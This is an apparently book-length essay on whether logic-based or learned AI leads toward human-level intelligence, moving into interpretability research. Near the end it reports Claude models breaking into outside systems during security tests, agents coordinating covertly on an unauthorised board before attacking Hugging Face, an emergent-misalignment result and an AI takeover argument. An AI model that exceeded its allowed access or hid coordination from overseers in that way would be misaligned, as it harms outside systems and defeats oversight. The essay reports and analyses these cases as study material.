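Researchers drew the wider conclusion because similar upsets occurred in speech recognition, translation and other fields. Cardon and colleagues interviewed French pioneers, one of whom said that for people who had spent their careers putting knowledge into programs, it was like watching a socialist regime collapse after a lifetime of believing in it. Companies also moved quickly, and within months of the contest Google agreed to pay $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever.

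### Did the hardware choose the winner?

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave a less flattering explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is just as good. Training a network takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which can happen at the same time. Graphics processors handled this much better than ordinary processors because they were designed to draw video games.

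By 2009 researchers had used graphics cards to train networks up to 70 times faster. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two such cards. At a seventieth of that speed, training would have taken about a year, too long for most graduate students to repeat.

Hooker's argument explains the timing better than the outcome. Symbolic researchers had the hardware advantage for decades, with privileged access to scarce computers in the 1960s and machines built specially for their programming language in the 1980s. Even after much faster computers became available to everyone, Cyc's general theorem prover still ran out of time. Hardware did not revive connectionism either. Papert noted that the experiments of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", but they had to wait until someone made backpropagation widely known. Hardware matters most for explaining the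 quarter of a century between then and AlexNet.

Her warning applies more strongly to ideas that nobody has tried at full scale. Chip makers now design their products around the arithmetic that transformers need, so even a promising system of a different kind would run badly on them at first. The success of neural networks is strong evidence that they beat the symbolic systems people built, but weaker evidence that no other approach could do as well.

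### How McCarthy's predictions turned out

In slides from 2004, McCarthy estimated how long human-level AI would take: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He denied that bigger neural nets or computers a thousand times faster would be enough, and thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

McCarthy was probably right that size alone would not suffice and wrong about where the missing ideas would come from. A larger version of a 2004 network could not have done what current models do. Researchers also needed the transformer, training on huge amounts of ordinary text, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. McCarthy was looking for advances in the theory of common sense, such as how to reason about the reality behind appearances, but none of these developments came from such a theory. In the same slides, however, he acknowledged that imitations of biology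 such as neural nets "should work eventually" if they took a more general approach.

In 2005 he named two things that programs could not do, one of which was to play Go at master level. In slides from the year before, he had blamed the weakness of Go programs on a gap in theory, because nobody had worked out how to divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its builders combined search with networks that had learned to judge whole positions, without filling the gap in theory.

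Go programs still had a weakness after this victory. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program by using a trick that another program had discovered. Pelrine slowly built a large ring of stones around one of the program's groups, and the program failed to defend the group in time. A person can easily see such a ring. The failure resembles Minsky and Papert's problem of connected figures, because recognizing the ring also requires combining evidence from distant parts of a picture. However, their theorem does not apply to the Go networks, which had many layers.

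The other missing ability was learning science from the Internet. Language models now do this in at least one sense, because much of their scientific knowledge comes from web pages. In 2024 OpenAI's model o1 scored 78% on a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, compared with about 70% for experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited. But reading a paper while answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so unless the model keeps notes, it has to read the paper again the following week, when a student would usually still remember it.

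The 2004 slides also listed what any human-level system must be able to do, whether it used logic or imitated biology, so the list is a fair test for networks. McCarthy gave no way to score it, though, and the verdicts below are matters of judgment.

| McCarthy's requirement | Learned systems by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accept new facts from people | Met for facts in the current conversation, but lasting memory usually depends on notes or further training |
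| Know the everyday world, such as the fact that dogs are flexible solid objects | Largely met in words, less reliably in physical action |
| Take account of other agents' likes, goals and fears | Largely met when these come up in conversation |
| Revise its own concepts without human help | Partly met by agents that keep notes and rewrite their own tools |
| Take in new information without a redesign | Largely met, though irrelevant remarks have misled some models |
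| Reason about ill-defined things, such as the welfare of a chicken | Met |
| Reason about what would have happened otherwise | Met in ordinary cases |
| Observe its own mental state | Doubtful, since a model's account of its reasoning may be wrong |
| Combine reflex and deliberate action, such as finding keys in a pocket | Weakest, although robots can tidy some kitchens they have not seen before |

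The fifth row, McCarthy's elaboration tolerance, matters most for the race. A language model can incorporate a new fact, such as there being one oar on each bank, from a single English sentence, without anyone rewriting an axiom. McCarthy had wanted a logical language that was as tolerant of such additions as English is, and learned systems largely got around that problem by using English.

### What is still in dispute

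By December 2026 the strongest learned systems work as agents for long periods, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and score near the maximum on the ARC-AGI games. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No system built mainly from hand-written logic comes close to this range of abilities, so learning is far ahead if the race is judged by general ability so far.

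Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length was about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

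People can accept these results and still dispute the label "human-level". When Kwa and colleagues required success 80% of the time instead of half, the tasks had to be about five times shorter. Employers would not usually call an employee competent for doing good work on half of all assignments. The tasks also had clear answers, unlike much of what people do at work. And McCarthy's definition of human-level AI doesn't specify which people the machine has to match, though a system may be better than nearly everyone at proving theorems and worse than a ten-year-old at finding a household object.

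Experts' forecasts change with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. The combined answer was 2047. For being able to automate every *occupation*, it was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled idea of what they were forecasting.

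In a later survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general human-level intelligence. This is the best evidence that McCarthy's "No" was still the majority view among researchers who answered, most of them academics. It is less useful as a forecast, because it is unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which was just taking off in early 2025, and because a respondent could expect scaling to fail but another learning method to succeed soon.

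LeCun holds roughly that position, and has long argued that text provides too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver some two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, and has learned how objects move and fall with hardly any reading. The text used to train a large language model contains roughly the same amount of data, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

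LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. It predicts a compressed description of the next scene rather than every pixel, since nobody can predict the movement of each leaf on a tree. To act, the system tries out possible actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is impressive for so little robot data, but the model is far from matching the abilities of the language models it is meant to replace. LeCun left Meta later that year to start a company based on the idea.

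The other main dissenters are Sutton, who wants systems that learn from their own actions, and Marcus, who wants explicit symbols alongside the network. McCarthy would have agreed with parts of each proposal, but all the proposals still centre on learning, and none requires people to first write down what a human-level machine needs to know.

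## The reply that understanding matters

McCarthy preferred logic for what its success would teach people, so he could have lost the race and kept the preference. Someone who accepts that learning is far ahead might still regret the missing understanding for any of four reasons:

- Understanding intelligence was the aim of the science.
- People who understand a system can correct it by telling it something.
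- They can also predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tested.
- Before relying on a powerful system, people need to know what it is trying to do.

These reasons need separate tests, because an engineer with no interest in the science of intelligence may still want to know what goals a powerful machine is pursuing.

### The aim of the science

McCarthy wrote that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people do, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. By that standard, a language model's need for as much training text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes is evidence that nobody knows how a child learns to talk.

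At an MIT symposium in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the turn towards learning from massive amounts of data (transcribed in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*). Chomsky answered with a broader complaint, that the field had adopted a notion of success that was new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". He said that someone could film swarming bees and use statistics to predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists wouldn't care, because they do experiments to find out how bees communicate.

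Chomsky accepted some uses of statistics. In 1955 he assumed that a listener could find the boundaries between words by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. His former student Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables, but that it works much better if the program also uses the rule that each word has one main stress. Chomsky counted this as a real success because it combined statistics with a fact about language.

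Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gave the best-known answer in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. He agreed that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting its parameters one by one, but thought people could still learn from where it succeeds and fails.

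Norvig also doubted that a good theory has to be simple. "I before E except after C" is a simple theory of spelling. In a trillion words of English, "I before E" alone gives the right order 79% of the time, and adding the exception lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "society". A much larger table of letter sequences would be far more accurate, but he admitted it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works.

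Norvig gave a more direct reply using Chomsky's most famous example. In 1957 Chomsky observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, though no English speaker had met either before. He used this to argue against statistical models of grammar. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published from 1800 to 1954, and it assigned the grammatical version about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

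Norvig looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel science prizes to see whether science had really cared so little about prediction. He judged that all of the work was more about modelling the world accurately than about insight, though all of it had some theory, and he acknowledged that he might be biased. His use of the statistician Leo Breiman's argument is more persuasive. Breiman described one culture that assumes a simple process behind the data and estimates its constants, and another that accepts any function that predicts new data well. People in the first culture can end up studying their model instead of the world. Norvig illustrated this by recalling that the leader of the Viking missions said his job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars.

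Norvig was right about where language technology was going. But a perfect forecast of the next swarm wouldn't show whether bees leave an odour trail, and Norvig concedes in his own spelling example that accuracy doesn't guarantee insight. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, gave an example of the kind of question Chomsky wanted to answer. A theory of language should explain why no human language turns a statement into a question by reading it backwards, although that would be a very simple rule.

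Trained networks can help with such questions even when we don't understand how they work. In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues argued that programs like ChatGPT learn languages that humans can't learn as easily as ones they can. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small networks on English and on altered versions of it, such as one with the words shuffled and one with verb markers moved four words later. The networks learned ordinary English more easily. Using networks allowed an experiment that nobody could run on children, although the result doesn't explain why human languages are as they are.

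So this reason for wanting understanding survives for scientists, but it gives a company no reason to wait for the logic route.

### Correcting a system nobody understands

McCarthy wanted elaboration tolerance so that people could correct a machine by adding a sentence. The fear of machines that people can't correct is nearly as old as his proposal. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning programs could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control of such programs.

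Wiener accepted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might not do so until long after the machine had finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they send no signals about the body's position. An off switch is likewise of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it.

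Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted this passage twelve years later and said it had come true. His examples, such as the US military's systems for selecting targets in Vietnam, were ordinary hand-written programs rather than neural networks. Teams built them over many years using whatever techniques worked, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone used them. Decisions then followed rules that nobody knew explicitly. Nobody could safely change those rules either, because a substantial change would probably break the whole system.

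Weizenbaum contrasted these patchworks with two programs built on explicit theories, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics. Unless there is a bug, a user who thinks a Mathlab result is wrong must disagree with a particular piece of mathematics, and can check it. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree, but the Pentagon's programs had no author in this sense.

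Minsky, who was far more optimistic about AI, had noticed the same thing in 1967. He wrote that when a program grows by patches that its programmer only partly understands, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". Weizenbaum returned to the subject in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the book's introduction, which appeared in *Computers and People* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. McCarthy later summed up Weizenbaum's position as the view that AI is "obscene, anti-human and immoral". But in a reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own book to show that he saw no limit, in principle, to how intelligent a computer might become.

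Whether people understand a program also depends on who they are and what they want from it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) gave the example of an airline reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

A human-level logical system would probably have been easy to question about one answer but hard to understand as a whole. Cyc could print the premises behind an answer, which is the sort of clarity Mathlab had. But to foresee what a new axiom will do, a person has to know which existing axioms it will combine with. Ten million assertions form about 50 trillion pairs, and a chain of reasoning may use dozens of assertions at once. Hardly any of these combinations matter, but nobody can go through them all to find the ones that do. Chess programs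 have the opposite problem. A slide in the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* points out that someone may know how IBM's Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Being able to question a logical system's individual answers would still be a real advantage over a network for anyone who had to challenge a decision, but it is less than the understanding of intelligence that McCarthy hoped for.

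Trained networks can easily use new information given in a conversation, but changing what they have permanently learned is less predictable. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't then name A when asked about B. The models did this easily when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A logical system can use a single added equation in both directions.

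Training can also change things that nobody meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. Researchers the team surveyed beforehand did not expect this. Weizenbaum's programmers feared that a change would break their system, but this model kept working, and its behavior changed on questions that had nothing to do with code.

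### Conditions nobody has tested

Norvig has a neat example of what an explanation adds to a correct set of answers. Before the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes for `n` justices is:

`h = n(n − 1)/2`

A table with ten entries gives the same answers as the formula for any number of justices from 0 to 9. If Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45, but the table has no entry for ten. Each of the `n` justices shakes `n − 1` hands, and the formula halves the product because it counts every handshake twice. Someone who understands this can also adapt the formula to two hockey teams shaking hands after a game.

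Explicit rules help even when they are inadequate, because a reader can see what is missing. According to McCarthy, the 1970s expert system MYCIN diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors, provided its users stayed within its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, death or events in time. Anyone who read that list could predict, without testing the system, that it would be useless for deciding whether a dying patient should have a painful treatment.

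A medical study from the 1990s shows what can happen without such a list. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send lower-risk patients home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another program produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The rule fit the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and put these patients straight into intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The network had very likely learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, since every patient with asthma in those records had received the extra care.

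People rely on plenty of things they can't explain. In 2020 Hinton asked which surgeon you would choose if you had cancer, a human with an 80% cure rate or an AI with a 90% cure rate that cannot explain how it works. Most people would presumably choose the AI. The human surgeon's brain is opaque too, and the surgeon's own explanations may be wrong. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one. They said they chose it for its quality, and when asked about its position, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

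There is an even better reason in medicine to trust tests over explanations. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so they prescribed the drugs to save lives. Their explanation was plausible and partly right, but the drugs killed patients. When researchers later compared them with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

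However, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system fails with probability `p` each time, the chance that it passes `n` independent tests is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. So 3,000 clean tests are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but similar evidence for a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the later use. That assumption failed for the asthma patients, and for Thompson's evolved circuit when the temperature changed. Hinton's surgeon is a sensible choice for a patient like those in the 90% figure, but a risky one for other patients, because the figure may not apply to them.

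### Whether explanations cost accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a readable model can usually match the accuracy of an opaque one when the data have meaningful features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. She was attacking the common assumption that a model people can understand must be less accurate.

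Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can take in more than 130 items of information, and the company keeps the formula secret. An algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules produced this alternative:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
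3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. They may not be fair, but a defendant can read them and a lawyer can object to their use of sex or age. Clerks sometimes enter an item incorrectly in COMPAS, and because the formula is secret, a prisoner may be unable to show that the error changed the score.

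Rudin also argued more generally that many datasets have a large set of different models that predict about equally well. The larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model, though finding one takes work. She also criticized adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and if it always agreed, people could use it in place of the model.

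The pneumonia data support her. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up values read from a separate graph for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque methods in the comparison. The asthma mistake showed up in one of the graphs, and a doctor could correct it by redrawing the line. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven such readable methods with seven standard ones on 20 similarly structured datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

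Readable models may be less helpful than they look, though. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models for public policy. They also found no general trade-off between readability and accuracy, but people did not find the supposedly readable models clearly easier to understand than the opaque ones.

All this evidence concerns tables of meaningful features. The position is very different for more general abilities:

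| Task | Readable system | Opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting re-arrest | 67% correct, using only age and number of earlier convictions | 65% correct (COMPAS) |
| Ranking pneumonia patients by risk of death | 0.858 | 0.846 (a large set of decision trees) |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 13% solved (AlexNot) | 96% solved (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The first row comes from a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. Each pneumonia figure is the chance that the system assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

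Pixels and words are not meaningful features in Rudin's sense, since a person can learn almost nothing from a single pixel. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify a label by pointing to similar parts of known pictures, with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has built a readable system that can write software or discuss a legal case as well as a language model can. Rudin is therefore right about courts and hospitals that use a few dozen facts, which covers many of the decisions that worried Weizenbaum. For human-level AI, insisting on a readable system would currently mean giving up most of the ability.

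### What a powerful system is trying to do

Wiener also gave an early form of the argument that now matters most to people worried about AI safety. If people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, he wrote, they must put into it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A computer that runs a factory for maximum output may bankrupt the owner by producing bottles that can't be sold. A machine that learns strategy from war games might win on points in a way that destroys the country it was meant to defend.

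Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, developed this into a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, much as a farmer knows how to raise a crop, but don't understand the result. Their argument runs roughly like this:

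1. Developers can't read a model's goals in its weights, and can only train and test its behaviour.
2. Many different goals would produce good behaviour in training, so the model will probably end up with goals its developers didn't intend.
3. A system much more capable than people would pursue such goals by taking control of resources, and people would be unable to stop it.
4. Hardly any possible goals would lead such a system to keep people alive and well.
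5. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, so their first real test will be one they can't repeat.

They conclude that if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, everyone will die. To support their claim about unintended goals, they compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.

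The opening premise is the least controversial, but Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that it leaves out the access developers have to a model. Developers can examine and change every weight, rerun the model as often as they like, and use gradient descent to alter everything that contributes to bad behaviour. Nobody can do any of this to a human brain, yet parents and schools mostly produce decent people. These points show that developers have a lot of control, but they are weaker evidence that developers would know what to correct, since gradient descent responds only to behaviour that somebody has scored.

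Critics of the book have mostly attacked the later steps. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book moves too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones, and that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training because developers can test a model in many situations and retrain it. Clara Collier pointed out in *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk magazine, that the argument needs a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from each one's failures before building the next.

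Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system which couldn't take over gives little evidence of what it would do if it could. This is a fair reason for caution, but it makes their conclusion very hard to test and doesn't justify near certainty. Their case for needing understanding is stronger than their case for doom. If people could reliably read a model's goals, they could check whether the goals were the intended ones before giving the model any power, and most of the dispute about evolution would be unnecessary.

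The logic route would have helped only partly here. In McCarthy's airport program, the goal is a sentence anyone can check, `want(at(I, airport))`. But the owner of Wiener's bottle factory also knew exactly what goal the machine had, and he still did not foresee where it would lead.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show that developers may learn late what their systems will do. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

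In the other incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

These cases are better evidence for Wiener's point about timing than for the prediction that everyone will die, because neither involved a system with a settled plan against people, and ordinary human mistakes contributed to the break-ins that Anthropic reported. The companies had trained and tested these models and could read every weight, but they still learned about the behaviour only after it had happened, and they had to infer the reasons for it. METR judged from what the agents had done and written that their main motive seemed to be finding out how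 the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

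## Working out afterwards how a trained network does its task

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how it computes its answers. If it worked well enough, people could let learning find a solution quickly, then recover the understanding that McCarthy hoped to get from logic.

### From units to features

The obvious first step is to study one unit at a time. Researchers run the network on many inputs, collect the ones that make a unit most active, and look for what they have in common. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this work to the early years of deep learning. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

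Researchers can also start with a concept, such as harmful intent, and train a simple classifier to detect it from the network's activity. The usual version, a linear probe, is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the single units described earlier. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the network uses it.

Many units have no single obvious meaning. One well-known unit in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, explained such units by supposing that a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is something in the input, such as a colour or a topic, that the network represents by a pattern of activity. In superposition, the patterns for different features share units.

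*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two units:

| Colour | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can measure how much red is present by multiplying the two activities by red's numbers, adding the results, and outputting 0 if the total is negative. Red alone gives a total of 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other colours, so their outputs are 0. If red and green appear together, the activities are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two colours comes out at half strength. If all three appear, the activities cancel to 0, and the network can't distinguish this from no colour.

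The scheme works well only if few features are present at once. This is usually true of text, since a sentence about airports seldom mentions cheese. But neither unit represents a single feature. Unit 1, for example, rises for red and falls for both green and blue. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the natural candidates for sharing units. This is a problem for anyone looking for a dangerous behaviour that rarely came up in training.

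### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It converts the original network's activity `h` into a much longer list of feature strengths `z`, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild `h` from that list. Training minimises the average of this quantity over a large body of text:

`‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)`

`E` finds the strengths, and `D` rebuilds the activity by adding up one fixed direction for each feature, scaled by that feature's strength. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, so every active feature increases the penalty, and `λ` sets how large the penalty is. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the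 directions to compensate.

People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

The colours also show how this can go wrong. Suppose an autoencoder has learned directions for red, green and blue and can learn one more. Rebuilding red and green together takes two features at strength 1, with a total penalty of `2λ`. A single feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild the same activity with a penalty of `λ`. If the two colours often occur together, training will tend to produce a "red with green" feature, whether or not the original network represents that combination as a single feature. Barez and colleagues describe a similar fault in language models. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word also encodes its first letter.

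### Checking a label by changing the network

A label is only a guess about what a feature does. A feature that is active whenever the text concerns Texas might have no effect on what the model writes. Barez and colleagues recommend three tests, all of which involve intervening in the network:

- Necessity: if researchers turn the feature off, does the concept disappear from the output?
- Sufficiency: if they turn on only this feature, does the expected behaviour appear?
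- Specificity: does the change affect that concept and nothing else?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran tests like these on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and features for Texas become active along the way. When the team suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for "capital" produced answers that weren't capitals. The model evidently went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the team also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

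### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers, each from 0 to 112, and give the remainder after division by 113. Adding 50 and 100 therefore gives 37, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs without giving it a method.

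It learned to treat numbers as angles. For inputs `a` and `b`, the method runs as follows:

1. Turn the inputs into the angles `wa` and `wb`, where `w = 2πk/113` for some whole number `k`, and represent each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Add the angles, using `cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)` and the matching formula for the sine. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so this also takes care of the remainder.
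3. Give each possible answer `c` the score `cos(w(a+b−c))`, which reaches its maximum of 1 when `c` is correct.
4. Do this for five values of `k` (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add the scores.

Using several values of `k` separates the right answer more clearly from the wrong ones. With one value, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. With five values weighted equally, the scores are 5 and about 2.6. Few programmers would think of using trigonometry to add whole numbers.

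The evidence for this account starts with the weights. The ones that encode the input numbers contain only six noticeable frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them. The weights that lead from the 512 units in the main block to the answers are almost entirely made up of the sines and cosines of those five. And 433 of the units are each well described by a single frequency. The more persuasive evidence comes from changing the network and measuring the loss on its answers:

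| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove every frequency from the output except the five | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from what the last units pass on | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network is useless without the five frequencies. It does slightly better without the other frequencies, which suggests that those were only noise.

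The network soon got all its training pairs right but kept failing on new ones. After around 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%, an effect known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to study this change, measuring how well the network did at each stage when restricted to the five frequencies. They found that the circular method had been forming gradually since about round 1,400, which testing had missed. The sudden improvement came after the method was in place, when the network lost the answers it had memorised.

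This took much manual work on one tiny network, and it is unclear how far the result applies to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that produces its answers as images. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work on networks without a transformer's attention mechanism that learned the same arithmetic without these trigonometric formulas.

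### How a commercial model adds and rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku also does addition, but in quite a different way. Anthropic's researchers studied it with a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They built a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features replace most of the original units and are trained to produce the same results. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.

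When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model 36 + 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and a memorised result for 6 + 9 showed that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add by a separate process.

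The entry for 6 and 9 was active in unexpected places, such as when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the team swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. While one exact method accounts for nearly everything the small network does, Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with a memorised table. The researchers did not establish how the model recognises that a journal citation calls for addition.

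They also studied how the model rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made it write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, the team inserted features for a chosen word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. So a system trained to predict one token at a time had learned to pick a rhyme in advance and write towards it. The team found such planned words in only about half the poems it examined.

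Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### How much the methods miss

Barez and colleagues collected several measurements of how well these methods work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues added a particularly worrying one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They generated artificial activity from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find.

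| Measurement | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which an 18-layer model and its replacement favour the same next token | About 50% | Barez and colleagues |
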